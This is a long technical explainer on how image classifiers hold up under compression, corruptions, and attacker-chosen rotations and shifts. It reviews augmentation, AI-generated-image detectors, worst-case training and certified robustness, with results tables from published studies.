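| Wide standard ranges | 88% | 74% |
| Measured ranges | 88% | 75% |
| Measured ranges and generated views | 88% | 78% |
| Measured ranges and 4,000 catalogue photographs of new tools | 91% | 80% |
| Measured ranges and 4,000 users' photographs of the same tools | 89% | 82% |

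If exactly one of two versions is right on 100 of the 1,000 test tools, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about one point. Measuring the ranges therefore made no detectable difference. Users' photographs clearly helped, adding seven points, but photographing new tools in the old way added five. The remaining two points are suggestive at best, so the company should repeat the test with more tools before paying users to photograph ones it already has.

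## Does it protect against compression, resizing and filtering?

Random rotation, zoom and shift give a classifier little protection against ordinary image processing. They move a picture's contents around but don't alter them as compression and filters do. Training on compressed or filtered copies helps, sometimes a great deal, but mainly against processing similar to that used in training.

### What a JPEG file throws away

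JPEG, the usual format for photographs on the web, saves space by storing fine detail less exactly. The software separates brightness from colour and cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. It then describes each block as a sum of 64 fixed patterns, ranging from an even tone to a fine checkerboard. The amount of each pattern is called its coefficient.

Most of the loss comes from the next step, quantisation. The software divides each coefficient $c$ by a step size $q$ and keeps only the nearest whole number. A program that opens the file multiplies by $q$ again and gets

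$$\hat{c} = q \cdot \text{round}(c/q)$$

With a step of 16, a coefficient of 23 becomes 23/16 = 1.44, which rounds to 1 and decodes to 16. A coefficient of 7 becomes 0.44, which rounds to 0, so that pattern disappears from the block. Fine patterns usually have small coefficients and large steps, so they disappear first. Lowering the quality setting, which usually runs from 1 to 100, makes the steps larger. JPEG also rounds each block separately, which can leave visible edges between blocks.

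Shrinking a picture averages neighbouring pixels. A row of thin stripes with values $(1,0,1,0)$ becomes $(0.5, 0.5)$, the same as a row of even grey, and enlarging the picture won't bring the stripes back. Blurring has a similar effect without changing the size. Colour and contrast filters change the pixel values but keep most of the detail.

*Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (De Silva, Sridhar et al., 2026) distinguishes photometric augmentations, which modify pixel values, from geometric ones, which rearrange them. Geometric augmentations can also change pixel values, because interpolation softens the picture. For example, shifting the striped row by half a pixel averages each pair of neighbours and erases the stripes. But standard augmentation adds nothing like block edges, noise or a colour filter.

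### How much accuracy corruptions cost

The usual test of robustness to such changes is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It applies 15 corruptions, each at five strengths, to ImageNet's validation photographs. The corruptions include JPEG compression, pixelation (the blocky look of an enlarged low-resolution picture), fog, contrast changes, and several kinds of noise and blur. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions but allow mirroring and cropping.

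Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each network $f$ with AlexNet. If $E^{f}_{s,c}$ is the network's error rate on corruption $c$ at strength $s$, its corruption error is

$$\text{CE}^{f}_{c} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

and the average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error. ResNet-50 scored 76.7%, with 77% for both JPEG and pixelation. On unaltered photographs it made only 55% as many errors as AlexNet, so corruption reduced its advantage. A related measure subtracts each network's error on unaltered photographs first. By that measure, ResNet-50 scored 105%, which means it lost slightly more accuracy than AlexNet did.

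ImageNet-C probably exaggerates the harm that everyday compression does to object recognition, because it corrupts pictures at about the network's input size. A photograph of 3,000 by 2,000 pixels shrinks nearly eightfold to fit a 224-pixel input, so an eight-pixel JPEG block becomes about one pixel wide. The test is more realistic for images that a website has already shrunk.

*Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) notes that ImageNet-C contains no shifts or rotations, so geometric augmentation alone could improve the score only if its benefits carried over to other kinds of change. The available results mostly show how much accuracy a network still loses with such training. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained all their networks with mirroring and crops.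 Their ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 76.2% of unaltered ImageNet photographs, 66.3% with JPEG compression, 58.3% with pixelation and 50.2% with out-of-focus blur. They trained no version without crops, so the loss might have been even larger without them.

### Augmentations that resemble the test

Geometric alterations clearly help against one corruption, motion blur. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained several networks on CIFAR-10, each with a single type of alteration, and tested them on motion blur. Geometric alterations helped considerably, while colour alterations didn't help at all.

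This is because they overlaid several altered copies of each picture. Averaging a row that has one bright pixel, $(0,0,1,0,0)$, with copies shifted one and two places to the right gives $(0,0,\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$, which resembles the streak left by a moving camera. Standard augmentation shows the network one shifted copy at a time and never produces this streak, so the benefit shouldn't be credited to ordinary random shifts.

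Mintun and colleagues then measured how much an augmentation resembles a corruption. They used the embeddings of a network that had trained with only the default augmentation. For each transformation $t$, they computed the average change it causes in the embedding, $g(t)$, over a sample of pictures. The distance from a set of augmentations $A$ to a corruption is

$$d = \min_{a \in A} \big\| g(a) - \bar{g}_{c} \big\|$$

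where $\bar{g}_{c}$ is the average of $g$ over random versions of the corruption. They computed this distance for 512 combinations of nine simple alterations. For 12 of CIFAR-10-C's 15 corruptions, its rank correlation with the error rate was above 0.6, so combinations that came closer to a corruption generally did better on it. Brightness was one of the exceptions.

The formula uses the closest augmentation instead of the average one because a network can learn from rare examples. When Mintun and colleagues mixed motion blur and impulse noise in training, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained it. An engineer who expects compressed files may therefore need to compress only a small share of the training pictures.

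If the gains come from augmentations resembling the test corruptions, they should shrink on unfamiliar corruptions. To test this, the researchers built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, including artificial sparkles and wave patterns. They set the strength of these corruptions so that the new test was about as hard as ImageNet-C for a network with default augmentation. The table shows the reduction in error, in percentage points, compared with that network.

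| Added in training | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Noise in square patches | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 17.1 | 9.4 |

DeepAugment distorts pictures by altering the internal numbers of an image-processing network. Adding noise in patches matched AugMix on the old test but gave almost no benefit on the new one. Networks whose robustness came mainly from other sources, such as design or extra data, did not do consistently worse on the new test, so it isn't simply harder.

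Even the smaller gains depend on which corruptions the test includes. If two of the ten corruptions are left out, the error rate is 57.3% with AutoAugment and 57.2% with patch noise, against 57.4% for the default. This is also a reason for caution about experiments that remove only the tested changes from training, as Efe and Temizel did, because similar changes left in training may still help.

### Why training on noise helps with compression and hurts in fog

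Yin and colleagues explain many of these gains and losses by frequency. A picture is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies form broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies form fine texture and sharp edges. Low frequencies are strongest in photographs. Gaussian noise, which changes every pixel independently, is equally strong at all frequencies, so it overwhelms fine texture but leaves the broad pattern mostly intact. A network trained on noisy pictures learns to rely less on fine texture.

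The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over five strengths. All three networks trained with mirroring and crops.

| Test pictures | Nothing added | Noise added | AutoAugment added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 93.7% | 96.9% |
| JPEG compression | 80.1% | 90.8% | 81.4% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 70.7% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 88.4% |
| Motion blur | 80.8% | 77.2% | 84.9% |
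| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 94.6% |
| Changed contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 95.3% |

Training with noise raised accuracy on JPEG-compressed images by more than ten points, although the network hadn't trained on JPEG compression. It also cut accuracy on images with changed contrast by 25 points, because fog and contrast changes mostly affect the broad patterns that the network had come to depend on. AutoAugment, which mixes geometric and colour changes, did well on blur and contrast but hardly helped with compression and slightly reduced accuracy on pixelated images. Yin and colleagues had removed the contrast and brightness changes from AutoAugment, though related colour changes may have remained.

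In a direct test, a filter in front of a network removed high frequencies from every picture. On CIFAR-10-C, accuracy rose to 91.6% on pixelated pictures and fell to 81.9% on foggy ones, as the frequency account predicts. But on ImageNet, a similar filter lowered accuracy on JPEG pictures from 66.3% to 56.9%, while training on noise raised accuracy to 70.0%. The filter also removed useful detail, reducing accuracy on unaltered photographs by more than five points.

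The account fails more clearly for fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average strength at each frequency as the fog corruption. In the heaviest fog, its accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for the ordinary network. Random noise can match fog's frequencies and still look completely different from fog. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) also points out that most of the content of natural images is at low frequencies, so a network can't ignore them as easily as fine detail.

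Training on a wide range of corruptions did better. Yin and colleagues trained separate networks on all the available corruptions except one, then tested each network on the one left out. Accuracy was 88.1% for JPEG, 93.7% for pixelation and 90.2% for contrast, all well above the ordinary network's scores. Such training usually includes a corruption similar to the missing one, such as another type of blur. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe earlier work in which training on a single type of blur wasn't enough to make a network robust to others. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes augmentation as a dominant approach to corruption robustness.

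### When the answer is in the fine detail

A network that learns to ignore fine detail can still recognise dogs well, but it can fail badly at tasks that depend on that detail. Salem and Diab (2026), in *Structural Preservation Governs Data Augmentation in Deep Learning-Based Laser Speckle Material Classification*, trained networks to identify 30 materials from the grainy pattern that laser light makes on their surfaces. Whenever they blurred the training images, the score fell below 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 1 that counts every material equally. Rotating the images had no significant effect. Because they tested on unblurred patterns, the experiment doesn't show whether training on blur would have helped with blurred ones.

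Detectors of AI-generated images face a similar problem. Many look for small regularities that a generator leaves between neighbouring pixels. JPEG compression may remove these regularities even when the subject of the image is still recognisable.

Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (2025), in *TrueFake*, tested this by uploading 60,000 real and generated pictures to Facebook, X and Telegram and downloading them again. Telegram compressed at a quality of 85 and X at 87, while Facebook varied between 61 and 92 depending on the picture. All three also shrank large pictures.

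The detectors were trained only on pictures that hadn't been through a social network, though some training recipes included artificial compression. The table shows each detector's average accuracy before and after the pictures went through Facebook, calculated from the paper's results for eight generators and two collections of real photographs.

| Detector | Compression in training | Generated pictures | Real photographs |
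|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | none described | 60% → 6% | 99% → 100% |
| P2G | no | 91% → 54% | 100% → 100% |
| CLIP-D | yes | 93% → 88% | 97% → 89% |
| R50-ND | yes | 79% → 81% | 100% → 93% |
| MISLNet | yes | 61% → 76% | 98% → 42% |

NPR, which compares pixels within two-by-two squares, labelled nearly everything real after the pictures were uploaded to Facebook. P2G and CLIP-D both build on CLIP, a large network trained to match pictures with captions, yet P2G's performance fell far more. This may be because only CLIP-D trained on compressed pictures, but the two detectors also use CLIP in different ways. R50-ND's small average gain came from StyleGAN3, an older generator whose pictures it had missed completely before the upload. MISLNet had trained on compressed, blurred and resized pictures, but it caught more generated pictures after the upload only because it also began to label most real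 photographs as fake.

X serves as a control because it leaves pictures of up to 768 by 768 pixels unchanged. For the two generators that produced pictures this small, accuracy was practically the same after uploading to X as before. This suggests that the processing, and not something else about uploading, caused the losses.

The results fit the view that training on the expected processing helps, but we can't tell from them by how much, because no detector was tested in two versions that differ only in augmentation. Dell'Anna and colleagues report that in an earlier study of generated faces, detectors kept their accuracy when they were trained further on pictures shared through social networks.

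### Newer detectors, and a trap in testing them

*Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) tested five detectors, without retraining them, on pictures from 20 sets, changing one kind of processing at a time. The score is the average of the accuracy on real pictures and the accuracy on generated ones, so random guessing gives 50%.

| Detector | JPEG quality 100 | Quality 70 | Quality 30 | Half size |
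|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 74.7% | 73.2% | 64.8% | 71.2% |
| DRCT | 73.4% | 71.1% | 64.7% | 63.1% |
| DDA | 85.0% | 77.2% | 70.5% | 75.4% |
| GAPL | 91.3% | 85.8% | 74.7% | 92.7% |
| CuRe | 92.8% | 92.7% | 90.4% | 92.2% |

CuRe is the paper's own method, so independent tests would be useful, but its results show that some evidence can survive heavy compression. *Effective Synthetic Image Detection via Noise Residual Clustering* (2026) also reports a loss of less than five points at quality 30 on pictures from StarGAN, an older generator. GAPL lost 17 points from heavy compression but apparently none from halving the picture's size, so a good result on resizing doesn't show that a detector can handle compression.

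Protection can also fail when compression is heavy. *FAIR* (2026) introduced a training method that raised one detector's accuracy by 18.6 points at quality 95 but lowered it at quality 50. The paper attributes this to the block edges that heavy compression creates, which mislead a detector that has learned to rely on larger structures. Results also vary by image generator. At quality 50, the detector proposed in *DailyBench* (2026) was 73.8% accurate on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 but almost perfect on those from Google's Nano Banana 2.

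File formats can distort all such comparisons. In GenImage, a widely used test collection, the real photographs are JPEG files. If the generated pictures aren't, a detector can score well by treating traces of compression as evidence that a picture is real. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) found a detector that seemed to improve when the test pictures were compressed. Saving every picture at quality 95 beforehand halved the apparent improvement, and nearly all the rest came from one old generator.

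The same bias can make compression look more harmful than it is. If a detector has learned that compressed pictures are real, compressing a generated picture will fool it even if the generator's traces survive. This could explain part of NPR's failure on pictures that had been through Facebook. In *TextRich* (2026), which tests detection of pictures made by GPT-Image-2, JPEG compression harmed NPR's performance most, and blur hardly affected it. The generated pictures were PNGs, which lose no detail, while some of the real ones were JPEGs. Compressing real and generated pictures in the same way during training removes this false clue, which may be as valuable as the robustness it provides.

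Detectors that use large general-purpose networks are often more robust than those that inspect local pixels. *RA-Det* (2026) found this for mild compression and blur. But P2G's losses show that using such a network doesn't guarantee robustness.

### Known and unknown processing

When an engineer knows how images will be processed, training on images processed the same way is a sound approach. For pictures sent through Telegram, for example, the engineer could shrink training pictures taller than 800 pixels and compress them at quality 85. For Facebook, the engineer would need to use a range of compression qualities. Dell'Anna and colleagues warn that platforms often change their processing, so the engineer would have to keep measuring it and retraining.

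Training cannot recover lost information. If a coefficient is 7 in a real photograph and 5 in a generated one, a quantization step of 16 rounds both to zero. A detector can learn to use only the differences that remain.

Chains of processing are harder to prepare for, because the outcome depends on the order and every setting. Suppose one app saves the coefficient of 23 with a step of 16, which rounds it to 16, and another app then saves the result with a step of 12, which rounds that to 12. Saving the original once with a step of 12 would have given 24. Cropping or resizing between the two saves moves the block boundaries and changes the coefficients again.

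Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, put 10,000 real and 10,000 generated pictures through two to six rounds of sharing on eight platforms. After sharing, 14 of the 17 detectors they tested caught fewer generated pictures, and the share caught by one, SAFE, fell by 97 percentage points. The best detector overall, DRCT-ConvB, caught 93.5% before sharing and 92.8% after. The researchers also printed pictures and scanned them, or photographed them from paper and screens, as someone might when checking an image in a newspaper. DRCT-ConvB caught only 64.3% of these generated pictures. *Simplicity Prevails* (2026) used the same collection and reports about 72% accuracy on both shared and rephotographed pictures for a simple classifier built on MetaCLIP 2, a large model related to CLIP.

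*NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which images went through one to five alterations in a row, drawn from 36 types. The organisers tried to stop teams from preparing for particular alterations by using different types in the training, validation and test sets. One team trained on about a million pictures at four levels of difficulty, from untouched files to chains of six alterations. Another started with single alterations and moved on to complex chains. Both approaches are sensible when the processing is unknown, but both teams also used very large networks and extra data, so the results don't show how much the alterations contributed.

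Mintun and colleagues likewise recommend reserving whole kinds of processing for testing and choosing ones unlike those used in training. The detector DIRE illustrates the risk of not doing so. In Li and colleagues' tests, it detected 89.7% of the original generated pictures and 90.3% of the shared ones, but only 1.4% of those that had been printed or shown on a screen and then recaptured.

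## What happens when an attacker chooses the rotation and shift?

Training on random rotations and shifts makes a classifier much more accurate, on average, on rotated and shifted pictures, but for many pictures some combination of rotation and shift still causes an error. An attacker who can try many combinations will find these errors. For example, someone who wants to get a banned photograph past an upload filter can submit it at one angle and try another if the filter rejects it.

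Suppose 20% of the allowed transformations of a photograph fool the network. One random draw then has a 20% chance of fooling it. The chance that at least one of ten independent draws fools it is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%, and a search through all the transformations always finds one that does. If every test photograph were like this, average accuracy would be 80% and worst-case accuracy would be zero. A different network might get four photographs in five right under every transformation and the fifth always wrong. Its average and worst-case accuracy would both be 80%.

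### Searching 775 combinations

Engstrom and colleagues ran this search on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They allowed rotations of up to 30° either way and shifts of about 10% of the image size (3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10, 24 for ImageNet). They compared standard training with training on random rotations and shifts from the same ranges.

| Pictures and training | Unaltered | Random transformation | Worst of 775 |
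|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, random rotation and shift | 99.5% | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, random rotation and shift | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| ImageNet, standard without random crops | 70.8% | 59.1% | 16.5% |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet, random rotation and shift | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |

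The augmented CIFAR-10 network was as accurate on randomly transformed pictures as on unaltered ones, so testing only random transformations would not have revealed a problem. But the search found transformations that made it misclassify four pictures in ten.

Standard augmentation with random crops nearly doubled the ImageNet network's worst-case accuracy, from 16.5% to 31.4%. Adding random rotations and shifts raised it by only another 1.5 points, compared with gains of 56 points on CIFAR-10 and 70 on MNIST. MNIST is probably the easiest case because the black filler at the edges matches its black background.

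Only a few transformations fooled the network on most pictures, but on a sizeable share of pictures at least 20% of them did. The angles that cause errors don't form a single range, so the network may classify a picture correctly at 10° and 14° but not at 12°.

The usual method, a gradient attack, is surprisingly weak at finding harmful rotations and shifts. It calculates which small change to the angle and shift would raise the loss, makes that change and repeats, here 200 times. It often gets stuck at an angle where every small change lowers the loss, even when a distant angle would raise it much more. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, the gradient attack left accuracy at 62.7%, while trying ten random transformations cut it to 20.1%. The gradient attack didn't lower the augmented ImageNet network's accuracy at all, so anyone who tested with it alone would have wrongly concluded that the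 network was secure.

An attacker using random tries or grid search needs only the network's answers, not its weights. A website could limit how many versions of a picture each user may submit, but ten random tries were enough to reduce accuracy sharply, to 47.8% for the standard ImageNet network and 50.6% for the augmented one.

### Why did augmentation help so little on ImageNet?

The 1.5-point gain in worst-case accuracy is hard to interpret because the augmented network was ten points less accurate on unaltered photographs. The 775 combinations of rotation and shift include leaving the photograph unaltered, so a network's worst-case accuracy can't exceed its ordinary accuracy. Of the photographs each network classified correctly when unaltered, the standard network also classified 41% correctly under every other combination, and the augmented network 50%. Augmentation therefore improved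 stability more than the 1.5-point gain suggests.

More surprisingly, augmentation lowered worst-case accuracy under shifts alone from 60.4% to 45.7%, even though the network had trained on shifts. Under rotations alone, augmentation raised it slightly, from 45.0% to 47.3%. The augmented network was also more accurate on randomly transformed photographs than on unaltered ones.

A mismatch between training and testing is a plausible explanation, though this is only an inference. A random draw almost never gives a rotation and shift of exactly zero, so nearly every training picture had black filler at its edges and was slightly blurred by interpolation. Unaltered test photographs have no such filler or blurring. The same mismatch might explain the poor result for shifts. The five grid values are 12 pixels apart, so these shifts move a picture by whole pixels and leave it sharp. Random shifts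 usually include a fraction of a pixel, which blurs the picture, and the network got 70.3% of randomly shifted photographs right.

A further test supports this explanation. The augmented network classified 66.0% of unaltered photographs correctly. Taking its most common answer across several altered copies of each photograph raised that figure to 72.4%. The same procedure lowered the standard network's accuracy by about three points. The augmented network could evidently recognise many of the photographs it had got wrong once they were altered to look more like its training pictures.

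To check whether the errors came from content lost at the edges, Engstrom and colleagues trained and tested on pictures placed on a black canvas large enough to keep each one fully in view. On ImageNet, augmenting with random rotations and shifts then raised worst-case accuracy from 15.4% to 28.5%, a gain of 13 points, compared with 1.5 without the canvas. With shifts alone, it rose from 28.0% to 45.3%. How much augmentation helps can therefore depend heavily on how the software treats the border.

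But the padded network lost nine points on unaltered photographs. Every picture on the canvas has a black border, so neither missing content nor the mere presence of black can account for most of that loss.

In tests on CIFAR-10, networks also adapted to the filler used in training. A network trained with black filler had a worst-case accuracy of 59.9% when the attacker's transformations left black gaps and 40.6% when the software filled the gaps by reflecting the picture. A network trained with reflections scored 41.5% with black gaps and 54.0% with reflections. Alternating between the two in training gave 57.0% with black gaps and 52.6% with reflections.

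Neither borders nor softening can fully explain the ten-point loss on ImageNet, because another network, described below, trained on the same kinds of altered pictures and lost no accuracy on unaltered ones. Taori and colleagues also tested ResNet-18s from the same laboratory, which lost less than three points with what appears to be the same augmentation. Something else about how Engstrom and colleagues trained their augmented ResNet-50s may have lowered their accuracy. A second network, trained on rotations of up to 40°, lost about as much, so the loss wasn't bad luck in a single run. The 32.9% is therefore probably a low estimate of what random rotation and shift can achieve on ImageNet.

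### Training on the worst of ten

An engineer can bring some of the attacker's search into training. For each photograph, the software draws ten random transformations, computes the loss on each copy, and adjusts the network using only the copy with the highest loss. In place of the average over random alterations, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{1 \le j \le 10} L(\theta; t_j(x_i), y_i)$$

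In the opening example, 20% of transformations fool the network. Ordinary augmentation would train on one of them 20% of the time, while the worst-of-ten method would do so 89% of the time.

Training on the hardest of ten rotated and shifted copies of each picture raised worst-case accuracy on ImageNet to 52.8%, compared with 32.9% for ordinary augmentation. Accuracy on unaltered photographs stayed at 76.1%. On CIFAR-10, worst-case accuracy rose from 58.9% to 69.2%. Training took about six times as long because the network evaluated ten copies of every picture instead of one. Searching all 775 combinations of rotation and shift at each step would find harder copies but take hundreds of times as long.

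The other defence Engstrom and colleagues tried is the voting procedure already mentioned. Training stays the same, and the network classifies several copies of each picture, each randomly rotated by up to 15° and shifted by up to 5%.

| Pictures and training | Unaltered, single answer | Unaltered, vote | Worst of 775, single answer | Worst of 775, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6% | 80.4% | 2.8% | 7.9% |
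| CIFAR-10, random | 90.0% | 92.7% | 58.9% | 69.7% |
| CIFAR-10, worst of ten | 91.3% | 93.4% | 69.2% | 77.3% |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0% | 73.2% | 31.4% | 40.2% |
| ImageNet, random | 66.0% | 72.4% | 32.9% | 44.5% |
| ImageNet, worst of ten | 76.1% | 74.9% | 52.8% | 56.5% |

Voting works best for networks that have trained on such copies. The standard CIFAR-10 network lost 12 points of accuracy on unaltered pictures because it was bad at classifying the copies it was voting on. Voting also multiplies the computation for every picture the network classifies, whereas worst-of-ten training requires extra computation only once. Because the copies are random, the network can give different answers for the same picture, so an attacker might succeed by submitting it again.

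Even with both defences, the ImageNet network misclassified more than two in five photographs under the rotations and shifts the search found, including photographs it got wrong before any change. Networks trained against small changes to individual pixels did no better under rotation and shift.

### Penalising a changed answer

Worst-of-ten training only asks the network for the right label on the hardest copy. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, added a penalty whenever the network responds differently to a picture and its copy. If $p(x)$ is the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the categories, one version of the loss is

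$$L(\theta; x, y) + \lambda \, D\big(p(t(x)),\, p(x)\big)$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two lists of probabilities differ and is zero if they are the same. Suppose the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for the original and 0.6 for a tilted copy, and "cat" gets the rest. Both answers are right, but $D$ is about 0.31, so training still pushes the two lists closer together. Hernández-García and colleagues had used a similar penalty on a network's internal responses.

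Yang and colleagues used almost the same search as Engstrom and colleagues. They trained a ResNet-32 five times with each method and tested on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house-number digits.

| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, worst of 775 | SVHN, unaltered | SVHN, worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.1% | 9.5% | 95.5% | 18.9% |
| Random rotation and shift | 89.9% | 58.3% | 94.0% | 82.6% |
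| Random, with penalty | 89.3% | 73.5% | 96.2% | 90.7% |
| Worst of ten | 91.8% | 71.2% | 96.0% | 90.4% |
| Worst of ten, with penalty | 90.4% | 77.5% | 96.1% | 92.7% |

The third row is the most useful for an engineer with limited compute. A penalty on one random copy per picture slightly outperformed worst-of-ten training in the search and used a fraction of the compute. Combining the two did better still and took only a little longer than worst-of-ten training alone. Raising the number of copies from ten to twenty gained less than a point on CIFAR-10 and took about three times as long.

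These figures are slightly too favourable, because Yang and colleagues chose $\lambda$ using worst-case accuracy on the test pictures, and because their grid missed some failures. When they tried 7,500 combinations on three CIFAR-10 networks, worst-case accuracy was 1.3 to 2.5 points lower than on the grid. Most of the gaps between methods in the table are much larger than that. A more important limitation is that both collections contain pictures 32 pixels wide, so the results don't show how much the penalty would help on ImageNet.

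They also compared these methods with networks designed to handle rotation. One such network treats an image the same way when it is mirrored or rotated by quarter turns, but its worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 16.9%, because the attack uses small rotations. Training it on random rotations raised this to 71.6%, below the 73.5% that an ordinary network reached with the penalty.

Yang and colleagues confirmed that gradient search is a poor attack, but they also used it to choose the training copies. Without the penalty, this gave lower worst-case accuracy than drawing ten at random (69.7% against 71.2% on CIFAR-10 and 87.3% against 90.4% on SVHN). With the penalty, it worked at least as well as drawing ten, and one version reached 78.9% on CIFAR-10, the highest figure for any network trained with a penalty. Training can evidently be effective without finding the worst transformation.

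Yang and colleagues prove that, in theory, a classifier can resist rotations and shifts chosen by an attacker without losing accuracy on ordinary pictures. They group together all the slightly rotated and shifted versions of one picture. If these versions share the same correct label, the best answer for one is the best answer for all, so giving the whole group one answer doesn't reduce accuracy. The proof assumes unlimited data, a network flexible enough to represent any rule that gives one answer per group, and groups that never overlap.

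SVHN fits the theory well. House numbers appear at many angles, and training with the penalty raised accuracy both on unaltered pictures and under the search. On CIFAR-10, however, every method in the table that improved worst-case accuracy slightly reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures. When data is limited and most subjects are upright, a network may have to use some of its capacity on angles that never appear in the ordinary test.

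### What a certificate guarantees

A search can prove that a network is vulnerable but not that it's secure, because a failure may lie between the combinations of rotation and shift that were tried. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no transformation in a given range changes the network's answer for a particular picture. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network gets right and for which the proof succeeds. If the proofs are valid, true worst-case accuracy lies between certified accuracy and the accuracy found by searching.

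Deterministic certification methods first compute the lowest and highest value each pixel can take under the allowed transformations, then follow these limits through the network. Ruoss, Baader and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with two pixels in *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness*. The first can lie between 0 and 0.25, and the second between 0.25 and 0.75. A step that computes twice the first, minus the second, plus 0.25 therefore gives a result between −0.5 and 0.5. Following the limits through the remaining steps puts the wrong category's score between −1 and 0 and the right one's between −0.375 and 0.875. Because these ranges overlap, the method cannot prove that the right category always scores higher.

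That failure doesn't mean the network is vulnerable. The limits treat the two scores as if they could vary independently, but both depend on the same pixels. Ruoss and colleagues keep track of that dependence and show that the right score is always at least 0.125 higher. Much of the research on certificates is about keeping the limits tight without making the calculation too slow. Ruoss and colleagues certified smooth distortions of small pictures. They recommend specialised methods for pure rotations, which can cause large movements in pixels that are far from the centre.

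*GSmooth* (2022) calls the performance of deterministic methods on realistic datasets unsatisfactory. The newest such method, Super-DeepG, covers rotation, scaling, shearing and shifts. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) report in *Certified geometric robustness* that Super-DeepG is more precise and more efficient than earlier work, partly because it runs on graphics processors.

The alternative is randomised smoothing, which resembles voting but comes with a proven guarantee. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) developed this guarantee for random noise added to pixels. If one category wins by a large enough margin across many noisy copies of a picture, a small change to that picture can't alter the winner. The guarantee covers the combined classifier that takes the vote, not the original network. It is also probabilistic, because the software estimates the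 margin from a limited number of copies.

Interpolation makes this awkward to extend to rotations, because rotating a stored picture by 10° and then by 20° doesn't give exactly the same pixels as rotating it by 30°. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) handles this by bounding the interpolation error. *TSS* (2020) claims the first useful certificates of this kind for ImageNet against worst-case attacks, but its certified networks were less accurate on unaltered pictures.

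Either kind of certificate covers only the transformation in its formula. If that transformation is an in-plane rotation that leaves black corners, the guarantee does not cover a photograph taken with a tilted camera, which has scenery in its corners. It also does not cover a photograph taken from a different position.

### Certificates for a moving camera

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, certified movements of the camera itself. Their classifier combines the network's answers for many pictures of a scene, each from a slightly different camera position. The positions follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the winning category has an average probability of at least $p_A$ and no other exceeds $p_B$, the answer can't change for any movement along one axis that is smaller than

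$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share $p$ of the curve below it. With $\sigma = 10$ cm, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the guarantee covers movements of up to 12.8 cm. With 0.8 and 0.2, it covers only 8.4 cm.

The test used a simulated room with one of 20 objects on a table, 2.8 m from the camera. The simulation stores the whole room as a dense cloud of coloured points, so it can render the view from any position, including parallax and newly visible surfaces. The results table gives certified accuracy on 120 test views for ResNet-50 trained with and without random camera movements of the same kind.

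| Camera movement | Without camera movements in training | With camera movements in training |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards or backwards, up to 10 cm | 55.8% | 81.7% |
| Sideways, up to 5 cm | 50.8% | 70.8% |
| Up or down, up to 5 cm | 68.3% | 89.2% |
| Roll, up to 7° | 63.3% | 88.3% |
| Tilt, up to 2.5° | 56.7% | 86.7% |
| Pan, up to 2.5° | 71.7% | 96.7% |

Training on rendered camera movements raised certified accuracy by 20 to 30 points. The combined classifier was also 10 to 19 points more accurate when the camera was in its original position, so much of the gain came from greater accuracy overall. The smaller ResNet-18 gained only 2.5 points for forward and backward movement. Hu and colleagues didn't compare rendered movements with flat rotation, zoom and shift, so the experiment doesn't show whether the correct geometry caused the gains.

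Trained on camera movements without smoothing, ResNet-50 got 88.3% of the original views right, but only 63.3% when the researchers tried 100 sideways positions within 5 cm and counted any error as a failure. Smoothing raised the second figure to 80.0%.

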